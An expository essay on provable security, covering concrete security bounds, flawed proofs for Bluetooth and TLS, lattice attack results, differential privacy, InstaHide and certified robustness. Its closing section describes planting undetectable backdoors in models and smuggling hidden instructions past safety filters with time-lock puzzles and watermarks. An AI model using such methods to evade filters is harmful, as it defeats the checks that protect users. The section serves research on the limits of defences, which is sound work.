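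Cryptographers prove a scheme secure from a simple assumption instead of assuming that the whole scheme is secure because, Goldreich argues, people can judge a simple assumption much better than a complicated one. His example is the zero-knowledge proof, a procedure by which someone convinces another person that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Most people who hear the definition doubt that such proofs exist for any hard problem. But they do exist if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which almost everyone finds plausible. A simple assumption can also support many schemes, and researchers can attack it without studying any of them.

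### From "secure eventually" to numbers

The early definitions were asymptotic. They applied to schemes that allow keys of any length n. Such a scheme was considered secure if every attacker whose running time grows polynomially in n (as n² or n³, say) had a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. A proof under such a definition guarantees security for long enough keys, but doesn't establish how long they must be. It doesn't apply to ciphers with a fixed key length, such as AES-128.

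Mihir Bellare and Rogaway met this problem when they went to IBM after graduate school. Their colleagues seemed to use definitions and proofs when they wrote papers, but intuition when they designed real products. Rogaway was especially dismayed by Kerberos, a widely used login system. In a play written to explain its design, one character keeps proposing protocols and another keeps breaking them until he runs out of objections, a method that cryptographers thought they had left behind.

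Bellare and Rogaway's remedy was to replace asymptotic limits with actual numbers. They proved bounds on an attacker's advantage in terms of the attacker's resources, but never defined when a scheme is "secure". The user decides whether the bound is small enough.

Their analysis of CBC-MAC, published with Joe Kilian, shows what this achieves. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. The recipient uses it to check who sent the message and that nobody has altered it. CBC-MAC builds the tag from a block cipher, which encrypts a block of fixed length, such as 128 bits for AES. The sender encrypts the first block of the message, XORs the result with the second block, encrypts that, and continues to the end of the message. The last encrypted block is the tag.

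The proof involves two games. In the game for the MAC, the attacker obtains tags for q messages of its choice, each m blocks long, and then tries to produce a valid tag for a new message of that length. Its advantage is the probability that it succeeds. In the game for the block cipher, the attacker submits blocks and has to tell whether the answers come from the cipher with a random key or from a random reshuffling of all possible blocks. The theorem connects the two:

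chance of forgery ≤ insecurity of the block cipher + 2q²m²/2ⁿ

Here n is the block length in bits, and the insecurity is the advantage of an attacker who takes about as much time as the forger. The proof turns any forger into an attacker on the cipher whose advantage is smaller than the forger's by at most 2q²m²/2ⁿ. This term grows with the square of qm, the total number of blocks, because it comes from coincidences between pairs of blocks.

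Suppose that an attacker sees AES-based CBC-MAC tags for a billion one-kilobyte messages. A billion is about 2³⁰, and a kilobyte fills 64 = 2⁶ blocks. The extra term is then 2 × 2⁶⁰ × 2¹² / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁵⁵, or about one in 36 quadrillion. Anyone who trusts AES can therefore trust CBC-MAC for this amount of traffic.

The same formula can be applied to DES, the standard cipher before AES, which has 64-bit blocks. A one-kilobyte message fills 128 blocks, so a billion messages give 2 × 2⁶⁰ × 2¹⁴ / 2⁶⁴ = 2¹¹, or 2,048, which is useless as a bound because a probability never exceeds 1. To keep the extra term below one in a million, the user would have to change keys after about 23,000 messages, a limit that could not be calculated from an asymptotic theorem.

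The theorem requires all messages to have the same length because an attacker could otherwise forge a message. Suppose he learns the tag T of a one-block message M, where T is the encryption of M. Then T is also a valid tag for a two-block message that the sender never wrote, consisting of M followed by M XOR T. Encrypting the first block gives T, XORing T with the second block gives M, and encrypting M gives T again.

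### Discovered or constructed?

Rogaway concludes from this history that cryptography is socially constructed, meaning that its standards reflect the habits and tastes of its researchers more than mathematical necessity. Definitions were asymptotic because the first people to write them were theorists used to asymptotic statements. It took 15 years for anyone to adapt Goldwasser and Micali's definition to schemes with a shared key, a delay Rogaway attributes mostly to lack of interest. Academics in the United States never did much work on breaking symmetric ciphers, while this research flourished in Europe, Israel and Japan.

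Rogaway's best example is the rule that encryption has to involve randomness. When he and his colleagues wrote their 1997 definition, they saw no alternative. But programmers kept failing to supply good random numbers, so between 2000 and 2006 Rogaway and others redefined encryption to take an additional input, a value that the sender uses only once with each key. This value can be a simple counter. The attack with two different messages no longer works, because the two encryptions of zeros now have different counters. The new definition also requires that the recipient be able to detect tampering, which many engineers had wrongly assumed encryption already ensured. The current version of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, allows only this newer kind of encryption.

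Rogaway contrasts his view with Goldreich's, which he calls realist. Goldreich insists that cryptography is part of science. He argues that it needs rigour because of its subject, since designers can rely on intuition for ordinary situations but attackers deliberately create extraordinary ones.

Rogaway and Goldreich disagree more about what makes a definition good than about proofs. The forgery with mixed message lengths would work regardless of anyone's preferences, and Goldreich accepts that a field owes its most fundamental concepts to intuition. But he judges a definition by comparing it with an ideal, such as a perfectly private channel, while Rogaway judges it by how many people and papers use it. The history of encryption supports Rogaway's view. The 1997 definition described a private channel quite well, but engineers still made mistakes because they needed more than privacy.

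### A proof about a different protocol

A proof can also be misleading even when the definition is fine. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) discuss Bluetooth pairing, in which two devices, such as a phone and a car radio, agree on a secret key. In one mode, both devices display a six-digit number and the owner confirms that the numbers match.

Each device starts with a secret whole number and uses it to compute a point on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added by a fixed formula. The devices exchange their points. Each then multiplies the point it received by its own secret number, using repeated addition. Both arrive at the same new point, and its x-coordinate becomes the key. An eavesdropper can't feasibly calculate the key, but an attacker between the devices could substitute his own points. The devices therefore also exchange two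 random numbers, and each computes the six digits from these and the x-coordinates of the exchanged points.

In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a "rigorous proof of security" for this mode. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann presented an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. Their attacker changes both y-coordinates to 0 but leaves the x-coordinates unchanged. The six digits on the displays still match because they don't depend on y. A point with y = 0 lies on a different curve, and adding it to itself gives that curve's equivalent of zero. A device with an even secret number therefore ends up at zero, which many implementations turn into the key 0. In a quarter of all pairings, both secret numbers are even, and both devices then use a key that the attacker knows.

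Lindell proved a theorem about a protocol that computes the six digits from the complete points. In that protocol, the attack would make the displays differ with probability 0.999999. He treated the curve as an abstract group, whose elements have no coordinates, so his model could not represent a check that uses only one coordinate of a point. The real devices could have stopped the attack by checking that each point they received was on the right curve.

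### Koblitz and Menezes against Goldreich

Long before the Bluetooth attack, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) argued in *Another look at "provable security"* that the theorem-proof paradigm is "often of limited relevance" in cryptography and frequently leads to confusing papers. They would keep proofs, which in their view make authors more precise and rule out some kinds of attack, so that testers can concentrate on others. But a security proof depends on a description of the protocol, a definition of the attacker, an assumption and a chain of reasoning, and they found failures in all four.

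The history of TLS shows how security proofs can rest on bad definitions. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the way TLS combined a MAC with encryption was secure, and assured users that current implementations were safe. His model omitted the padding, the extra bytes that fill up the last block of a message. Two years later, other researchers showed how to recover parts of messages by sending altered versions to the recipient and finding out whether it rejected them for bad padding or a bad MAC. An updated version of TLS made the two rejections take almost the same time. In 2011 Paterson and two colleagues proved this version secure, assuming attackers can't tell the rejections apart. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson broke it by measuring the small remaining difference in time. They correctly pointed out that their attack did not contradict the proof.

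Assumptions can be poor too. Koblitz and Menezes complain that many papers invent a new "hard" problem just to prove one scheme secure. For one such scheme, the designers claimed that an attack would take at least about 2⁸⁰ steps, but other researchers found the private key in 5 minutes for one version and 30 minutes for another. Few people try to solve these problems. A solution might discredit the proof without breaking the scheme, and the designers could then publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem.

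Even a correct reduction from a good assumption may guarantee very little. The distinguisher in the example above keeps half of the attacker's advantage, which is excellent. But if a reduction loses a factor of 2⁴⁰, and solving the hard problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, the theorem rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps. Koblitz and Menezes call this loss a tightness gap. Their most extreme example is a generator of random-looking bits. People had taken its asymptotic theorem to justify extracting nine bits per step at a common key size. When Koblitz and Menezes put that size into the best concrete version of the theorem, the limit on the attacker's running time was negative, so the theorem guaranteed nothing.

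Bellare himself made a subtler mistake in a 2006 paper on NMAC, a MAC built from a hash function, which condenses data of any length into a short string. He concluded that NMAC was secure for up to about 2⁴⁴ queries with one popular hash function. But his reduction used a pair of messages that must exist, though nobody knows how to find them. His assumption therefore also had to hold against attackers who are given information of this kind, which makes them much stronger. Koblitz and Menezes redid the calculation and got at most 2²² queries, about four million. They also list ten prominent proofs that contained outright errors.

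Goldreich wrote his essay in reply to their first article and called its claims "utterly wrong". He says that when a scheme with a proof fails, people should blame the definition, because the proof established exactly what it was supposed to. He sees mistakes in proofs as a reason to apply the method more carefully. He adds that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often, though he gives no figures.

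Goldreich particularly objects to how Koblitz and Menezes treat small changes to a scheme that has a security proof. If one bit of the scheme seems to have no purpose, they would often trust the simpler version without it. Goldreich replies that people understand why the original is secure only through the proof, and the proof uses that bit.

The sides are reversed on the random oracle model, in which a proof treats a hash function as a box that gives a fresh random answer to every new input. No real hash function does this, and researchers have constructed schemes that are secure in the model but insecure with any real function. Koblitz and Menezes defend the model because all these schemes are contrived and more than two decades of work have produced no natural one. They also argue that avoiding the model can make schemes worse. In one family of schemes, almost all those directly vulnerable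 to deliberately induced hardware errors are ones that designers had made more complicated to avoid random oracles. Goldreich wants to abolish the model, which he thinks people have come to worship like an idol. He considers it dangerous to dismiss the insecure schemes as contrived, since some attacks that once seemed contrived later harmed real systems. Judson and Feigenbaum say that nobody can settle such a question rigorously, and that researchers accept a model of this kind through a social process.

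Goldreich makes a good case for cryptographers writing proofs. His reply is less useful to an engineer deciding whether a theorem applies to a product. A Bluetooth manufacturer in 2010 had a published theorem supposedly about its pairing mode and no simple way to notice that the theorem described something else. Both sides dislike the phrase "provable security". Goldreich finds "provable" redundant, and Koblitz and Menezes prefer "argument" to "proof" because readers feel free to question an argument.

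### Machine-checked proofs

Some of these failures are errors of reasoning, which computers can catch. A researcher writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. If the program works correctly, a proof that passes has no gaps in its reasoning, however long it is.

Early results did not impress Koblitz and Menezes. In 2006 a paper reported that a program had more or less reconstructed Bellare and Rogaway's proof for a simple signature scheme. Koblitz compared the two and found that the program, with 14,800 lines of code, had only formalised an intuitive argument and produced no real reduction. In later, more ambitious work, one group wrote about 5,000 lines of code that implemented TLS 1.2 and used a program to verify the security of the code itself. The theorem is therefore about software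 that runs, which narrows the gap that misled Bluetooth's users. The proof still did not cover timing attacks or provide concrete bounds.

Checking a proof by computer doesn't show whether the researcher has described the right system or the right attacker. If Lindell had entered his abstract version of Bluetooth pairing into a proof checker, the proof would have passed. A checker could have exposed the problem only if someone had also formalised the actual specification, with its coordinates, since the proof would then have failed. Similarly, in 2019 Drucker and Gueron exposed gaps in both manual and automated analyses of a TLS 1.3 option when they found an attack that leaves a client wrongly identifying the party it is connected to.

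In 2021 Koblitz and Menezes still doubted that cryptographers would widely adopt such tools. In November 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, published four papers on cryptography. Its model Claude had found the results, and a computer had checked the proofs in the formal language Lean. Checking the steps was no longer the hard part, but a reader still had to compare the formal statements with the claims in the papers, as Number 10 points out in the blog post *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

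### An assumption under attack: the lattice results of 2026

The four papers concern lattices, regular grids of points in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers turned to lattices because a large quantum computer could break the older systems based on factoring. A typical lattice assumption is "learning with errors", or LWE. Someone chooses a secret list of numbers, calculates many sums of multiples of them, and publishes the sums with small random errors added. School algebra would reveal the secret if the sums were exact, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it when they contain errors.

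Plain LWE needs large keys, so designers often use variants called Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. In these variants, the numbers come in blocks of length n with an algebraic pattern, which lets a short key describe many sums. The number of blocks is the rank k. The US standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, both use Module-LWE. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks ignore the pattern, so cryptographers had treated the structured problems as no easier than the general ones.

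Claude found a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern and solves some versions of both problems in quasi-polynomial time. For a fixed rank, the running time is roughly n raised to a constant times log n. When n increases from 256 to 1,024, n^(log₂ n) grows from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰, whereas an exponential such as 2ⁿ grows from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴. Increasing n therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

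These figures show only how the number of operations grows. They leave out the constant in the exponent, and a constant of 20 would turn 2⁶⁴ into 2¹²⁸⁰. The exponent also increases with the rank, so the new algorithm scales badly against the standards, which keep n fixed at 256 and add security by raising the rank. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, used AI models to help estimate the actual number of operations. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations, though they are still far out of reach.

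The results therefore fall into the gap between asymptotic and concrete security. Taken literally, even the usual asymptotic assumption still holds, because n^(log n) eventually exceeds every polynomial. But cryptographers lost some confidence, because they had believed that the best attack was close to exponential. Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, went further in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), written before the paper was out, and said that cryptographers can no longer consider Ring-LWE and Module-LWE hard for quantum computers. Years earlier, he had asked why the standards didn't accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, and he never got an answer that fully satisfied him. After reading the paper, he added in an update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve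 how the algorithm scales with the rank.

The news for plain LWE was better. Anthropic reported no improved attack on mainstream systems without the algebraic pattern, and some of its other theorems strengthen the theoretical foundation of those systems. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for their security, but the evidence is of two kinds. The theorems will stay true, while a failed search by a capable AI model is a stronger version of the evidence designers relied on before 1982, when they trusted a cipher because skilled people had failed to break it. Reductions still require this kind of trust, but they concentrate it on a few simple problems. A single result about Module-LWE therefore raises questions about several standards at once, even though the proofs that rely on Module-LWE remain correct.

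CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, and says the open question is whether these improvements will reduce the resources needed to break the standards. It advises organisations to continue the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also advises them, where possible, to use the highest security level and combine schemes that rely on different assumptions. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to speed up the transition.

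Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already reported an attack on the signature scheme HAWK in July. CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slow certain searches must be. CIRG asks AI companies to publish their failures as well as their successes, including what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent on each. Without knowing the effort, nobody can judge how strongly a failed attack suggests that a problem is hard.

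## Mathematical guarantees for machine learning models

Cryptographers can write security proofs because they first define exactly what an attacker must not be able to do. Researchers have found workable definitions of this kind for two properties of machine learning models. Differential privacy limits how much a model reveals about any one person in its training data, and certified robustness guarantees that small changes to an input will not change the model's answer.

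### Differential privacy

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed differential privacy, a guarantee for publishing statistics about people or models trained on their records. If a hospital adopts it, anything the hospital might publish must be almost equally likely whether or not the data include a particular person's record. The hospital can't make the stronger promise that readers will learn nothing about any patient. For example, if its statistics show that smokers often get lung cancer, readers learn something about every smoker, including those who have never been to the hospital.

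To state this exactly, let M be the procedure that turns the data into a published result, with some randomness along the way. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

The parameter ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. If ε and δ are both 0, the records have no effect and the result is useless. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, one record can make a result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. The parameter δ allows for rare results that exceed this limit. It must be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of people, because publishing one random person's complete record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

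An old survey technique shows how randomness can provide this kind of privacy. An interviewer asks people whether they have cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has cheated says "yes" with probability 75%, and someone who hasn't says "yes" with probability 25%. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. One answer is weak evidence about the person who gave it, but the interviewer can still estimate the share of people who have cheated. If 40% of people say "yes", about 30% have cheated, since 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4.

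The definition of differential privacy is close to the game that defines secure encryption, in which an attacker also has to tell two situations apart. But differential privacy tolerates a much larger attacker's advantage. With ε = 1, the advantage can reach (e − 1)/(e + 1), or about 0.46, whereas a cryptographer might want it below 2⁻⁴⁰. Differential privacy has to allow more because readers must be able to learn something from published statistics, whereas an eavesdropper should learn nothing from an encrypted message. Its guarantee is still stronger than those for practical ciphers in one respect, because it needs no hardness assumption. Papernot (2018) points out in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that such guarantees hold whatever the attacker knows or can do.

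### The census and the number 19.61

Privacy losses add up. If a hospital publishes one table with ε = 1 and another with ε = 2, the two together satisfy the definition with ε = 3. A publisher therefore sets a total, the privacy-loss budget, and divides it among the tables.

For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau (2021) chose a privacy budget of ε = 19.61 for the data that states use to redraw voting districts, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing. The definition is the same as for ε = 1 and the proof is equally valid, but e^19.61 is about 330 million, so the proof guarantees almost no privacy. If someone thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a certain resident gave a certain answer, then with ε = 1, and leaving δ aside, the published data could raise that estimate to at most 2.7 in a million. With ε = 19.61, the guarantee would allow it to rise to 99.7%.

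This is an upper limit, and the tables may reveal far less. Results that come near the limit can be extremely rare, and the budget covers all the tables together. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) also gives a version of the definition that limits the distance between the two full distributions of results, instead of checking every set of results separately. Even experts seem to find these parameters hard to interpret, since the National Academies withdrew a statement about likelihood ratios after releasing the first version of the report.

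The privacy budget, ε, grew as people tried to use the data. For a test in 2018, the Census Bureau set ε to 0.25 and planned to warn that the data might not be accurate enough for any other purpose. By April 2021, ε had reached 12.2. Users then complained about errors in the counts for tribal areas and small towns, and about bias in those for racially diverse places. The bureau raised the budget again and allocated most of the increase to population and race figures. It refused requests for nearly perfect figures for individual blocks because these would have defeated the purpose of the system.

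According to Judson and Feigenbaum, the loudest critics accepted that privacy requires some loss of accuracy but thought the bureau was giving up far too much accuracy for a negligible gain in privacy. They also note that outsiders can understand the principle fairly easily, but that the choice of ε is much harder to debate. The theorem holds for every ε, so it doesn't help with this choice.

*Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020) explains that the system was not differentially private from end to end, because the bureau left some counts exact as a matter of policy.

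Still, the new method had the advantage of meeting Kerckhoffs's principle, because the bureau could publish the system's code without exposing anyone's data. In earlier censuses, it had mainly swapped data between households and kept the details secret. The bureau also said that the older methods no longer protected people against re-identification with modern computers.

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned "noise infusion" in its statistics. The order took effect immediately and without public comment, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). The text reproduced in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026) instructs the bureau to publish coarser figures instead and to withhold figures only as a last resort. Michigan Public's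 *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that some data experts fear the bureau will withhold a lot, and that data on neighbourhoods and rural areas are at risk.

The ban rules out differential privacy for these statistics. Without randomness, each dataset produces exactly one result. If changing one record ever changes that result, the original result's probability drops from 1 to 0, which no finite ε allows. A cipher that always encrypts a message the same way loses the encryption game for a similar reason.

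### InstaHide

Differential privacy also applies to machine learning, where M is the training procedure and the trained model is the published result. A method called PATE divides the records into separate groups and trains one model on each. The models then vote on the label of a new input, with noise added to the count. Each person's record influences only one model, so it can change at most one vote. A more common method adds noise at every step of training, which lowers accuracy. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, put the accuracy loss from a meaningful guarantee at over 20% even on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories.

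Huang and three colleagues at Princeton designed InstaHide to let hospitals train a model together without showing each other their images. Cryptographers have methods for computing on encrypted data, but these are far too slow for large models. InstaHide was meant to be fast and reduce accuracy only slightly. It first blends each image with several others, for example one from the private collection and two from a large public one, using random weights. The blended pixels are positive or negative numbers, and InstaHide flips the sign of each at random. The model trains on these scrambled blends.

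InstaHide's designers described it as encryption and its random choices as a "one-time secret key". The name recalls the one-time pad, a cipher with perfect secrecy that flips each bit of a message at random. This works because a bit has only two values, so a random flip hides which one it had. InstaHide instead flips the signs of pixel values. A pixel of 0.7 becomes either 0.7 or −0.7, so anyone can recover its absolute value by ignoring the sign. *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (Carlini, 2020) shows a photograph of a cat that looks like static after the random flips but is clearly a cat again once the signs are removed.

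The paper also included a theorem stating that finding the blended images is hard in the worst case, meaning that it is hard for at least one collection of images. Carlini accepts the theorem but says it is irrelevant to the privacy of ordinary photographs. Encryption needs a problem that is hard for nearly every randomly chosen key. The paper also called the scrambled versions of different images "indistinguishable", but it supported this with a histogram and a statistical test rather than a proof.

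The designers published a challenge with 100 private images, each scrambled in 50 ways. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved it within a week or so. They removed the signs and trained a neural network to recognise when two of the 5,000 scrambled images contained the same private image, which let them sort the scrambled images into groups. Within a group, the same private image appears with different weights and is mixed with different images, so each group provides many approximate equations for the private image's pixels. Solving the equations produced nearly identical copies of the originals. Carlini estimated that the attack would cost less than $20 in rented computing time.

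A second attack on InstaHide cost about $4. The designers had used an ordinary random number generator to choose which signs to flip, and an attacker can find such a generator's internal state by trying the possibilities. The attackers could then undo the sign flips exactly. This attack would have been impossible if InstaHide had deleted the signs.

About a month after the attack appeared, InstaHide won the $50,000 second place award in the Bell Labs Prize. Carlini first wrote that the designers had not withdrawn their entry, then added that they had told the committee about the attack and that it had made the award anyway.

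The designers replied that they never meant InstaHide to be as strong as RSA, a widely used encryption system, and that several hours on powerful processors was still a lot of computation for 100 images. They also said the challenge was unusually demanding because it released the scrambled images themselves, whereas in the intended use an eavesdropper would see only the updates that hospitals exchange during training. Hospitals could also train on public images first and then scramble each private image only about ten times, or use InstaHide only on images they submit to a finished model, which would need just one scrambled version each. In a revised version of the paper, the designers acknowledge that its security analysis "may need some revisions".

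Some of these defences failed. Carlini and his co-authors showed that an attack can succeed with a single scrambled version of an image if the attacker has the public images, and that blending in more images helps their main attack. In *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found that making simple changes to the images before scrambling them stopped the original attack, but they then broke the version with these changes too.

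Carlini's main complaint is that the paper never defined privacy, so nobody could refute its claim until the challenge appeared four months later. This is slightly too harsh, because the designers had conjectured that an attacker would need about N^(k−2) steps, where N is the number of public images and k is the number of images in each blend. For ten million public images and k = 6, that is 10²⁸ steps. But the conjecture did not specify how many scrambled versions of an image the attacker could see, and the attack exploited that omission.

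In *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team*, Schultz (2020) reports that Zhao Song, one of InstaHide's designers, later said that security depends on how quickly someone can break a system and what happens then. Bellare and Rogaway would probably agree, but they gave users a bound to calculate before relying on a scheme. InstaHide also has no security parameter, a number such as the key length that users can increase when attacks improve.

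Carlini and colleagues then proved that no other encoding could have met a cryptographer's standard. Suppose a method encodes n training examples so that a model trained on them is at least 51% accurate on ordinary data. Then, for any nontrivial task, an attacker can choose two datasets that differ in a single example and tell their encodings apart with an advantage on the order of 1/n, which cryptographers would not consider negligible. Differential privacy is compatible with the theorem because its definition explicitly allows a larger leak.

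### Certified robustness

Random noise can also protect a classifier from adversarial examples. The first such method, in 2019, used the mathematics of differential privacy, with small changes to an image in place of a change to one person's record. Later proofs gave stronger guarantees. The method, randomised smoothing, works like this:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
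2. Run an ordinary classifier on all the copies. The most frequent label is the smoothed classifier's answer.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower limit p_A on the probability of the most frequent label and an upper limit p_B on the probability of the second most frequent.
4. Calculate the certified radius, σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

A share p of the standard normal distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(p), so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within L2 distance 0.64 of the original image.

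The formula comes from the worst case. If 90% of the noisy copies of a picture are labelled "cat", the worst case is that all the other copies lie beyond a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations away, at a distance of 0.64. As the attacker moves the picture straight towards this boundary, the share of "cat" copies falls to 75% after a distance of 0.3 and to 50% after 0.64. No other arrangement of the labels makes the share fall faster. The result holds regardless of how the attacker searches or how much computing power he has.

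The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because the researcher tests the classifier on only a sample of the possible noise. The sample size also limits the radius. If σ is 0.5 and the researcher accepts one wrong certificate in a thousand, the radius is about 1.2 when 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, and only 1.9 when 100,000 do.

The standard attacker can change each number by up to 8 steps, which allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74 in an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A radius of 0.64 covers only a change of just under 3 steps in every number. A larger σ would increase the radius for the same p_A and p_B, but also make the copies harder to recognise. With σ = 0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, the noise already typically changes each number by more than 80 steps.

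Researchers usually report certified accuracy, as in *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026). This is the share of test images that get the correct label and have a certified radius of at least a chosen size. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10 using a different distance, L1, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all the pixel values. The best earlier method, from 2020, had a certified accuracy of 69.8% at a radius of 0.5, 50.3% at 1.5 and 29.2% at 3. An ordinary classifier labels about 95% of these images correctly, but without a guarantee.

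These radii are small. At a radius of 3, the attacker can move three of an image's 3,072 numbers from one end of the scale to the other. The standard attacker can make changes that add up to 96, but must spread them over the whole image. The classifier also has to train on noisy images. Without that training, the earlier methods reached only 10% to 13% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 10% for guessing. The new method has higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and certifies an image nearly ten times faster.

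Other methods give exact guarantees. Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the image with the range of values the attacker could give it, and calculates how these ranges spread through the model. For example, if a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b is between 0.5 and 1.1. The image is safe if the lowest possible score for its label is higher than the highest possible score for any other label. But the calculation treats each range as independent, so for a − a it gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, though the answer is always 0. Such errors grow from layer to layer. The method also needs special training and a lot of memory, so it is impractical for complex models, whereas smoothing works with almost any classifier.

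Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that these certificates are easy to misread. A certificate guarantees that nearby images get the same label, but that label may be wrong. A classifier that ignores the image and always gives the same label a probability of 0.75 would get a certificate for every image. Papernot gives the example of an insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. If it receives the records of someone who is only short-sighted, it still has to assign one of the three labels, and it could get a certificate for that label.

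Adversarial examples can have certificates too. If an attacker has already moved a picture of a cat well into the region labelled "dog", the certificate guarantees that the model will also label sufficiently similar pictures "dog". Researchers can count this as a failure in tests because they know the correct label, but a company that receives the picture doesn't know it and can't detect the error. Attackers can also use certificates to rule out places to search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend that only trusted people see them.

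This objection depends on the attacker's limits. If the attacker can't move a picture further than 0.64, and the picture that arrives has a certified radius of more than 0.64, the attack did not change the model's label, although that label may have been wrong from the start. If the attacker can move the picture further, or rotate it, the certificate does not cover the attack. The theorem is sound, but the assumed distance bound is doubtful, as it was for uncertified defences.

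### What cryptographers have proved impossible

Exact definitions also let researchers prove that a goal is impossible. In 2022 Goldwasser and three colleagues did this for detecting backdoors, which are hidden flaws that a model's maker can exploit later. Their construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The maker adds a part to the model that looks for a valid signature in tiny details of the input and changes the output if it finds one. With the key, the maker can trigger the backdoor by slightly altering almost any input. A tester who can only query the model will never find such an input, because that would require forging a signature.

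An inspector who could read the model's code might notice the part that checks signatures. For one training method, however, the same researchers hid a backdoor even from inspectors who see all the parameters and the training data. This result assumes that a variant of learning with errors is hard. The guarantee from smoothing holds for any classifier, including one with a backdoor, so a user who applies smoothing to a suspicious model is still protected within the certified radius.

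*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters, which are programs that block harmful prompts before a language model reads them or harmful answers before the user does. Its main theorem covers filters that run much faster than an untrusted model and must let ordinary prompts through. The paper proves that for some models, no such filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

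The proof relies on people being able to phrase a harmless request in many ways. A program writing such requests normally chooses among the possible words at random, but the attacker lets a hidden message determine the choices. The prompt looks ordinary to anyone who can't read the message, which is a time-lock puzzle that takes a set amount of computation to solve. In the best-known version, the solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't help, but whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instructions inside, but the filter doesn't.

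Each of these theorems needs its own assumption. One-way functions, which appear in the table, are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

| What no efficient program can do | Circumstances | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Find an input that triggers a backdoor | The tester can only query the model | Unforgeable digital signatures exist |
| Detect a backdoor with full access to the model | One particular training method | A variant of learning with errors is hard |
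| Filter prompts much faster than the model runs | The model can solve hidden puzzles | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Filter prompts at all | The attacker and the model share a secret key | One-way functions exist |
| Filter prompts at all | The model has a public key, which the filter also knows | Public-key encryption exists |
| Filter outputs, even with more time than the model has | The filter can't consult the standard of harm | Time-lock puzzles exist |

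Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. These filters fail too if there are watermarks (hidden signals in a text) that survive the rewriting, because an attacker can use one to carry the message.

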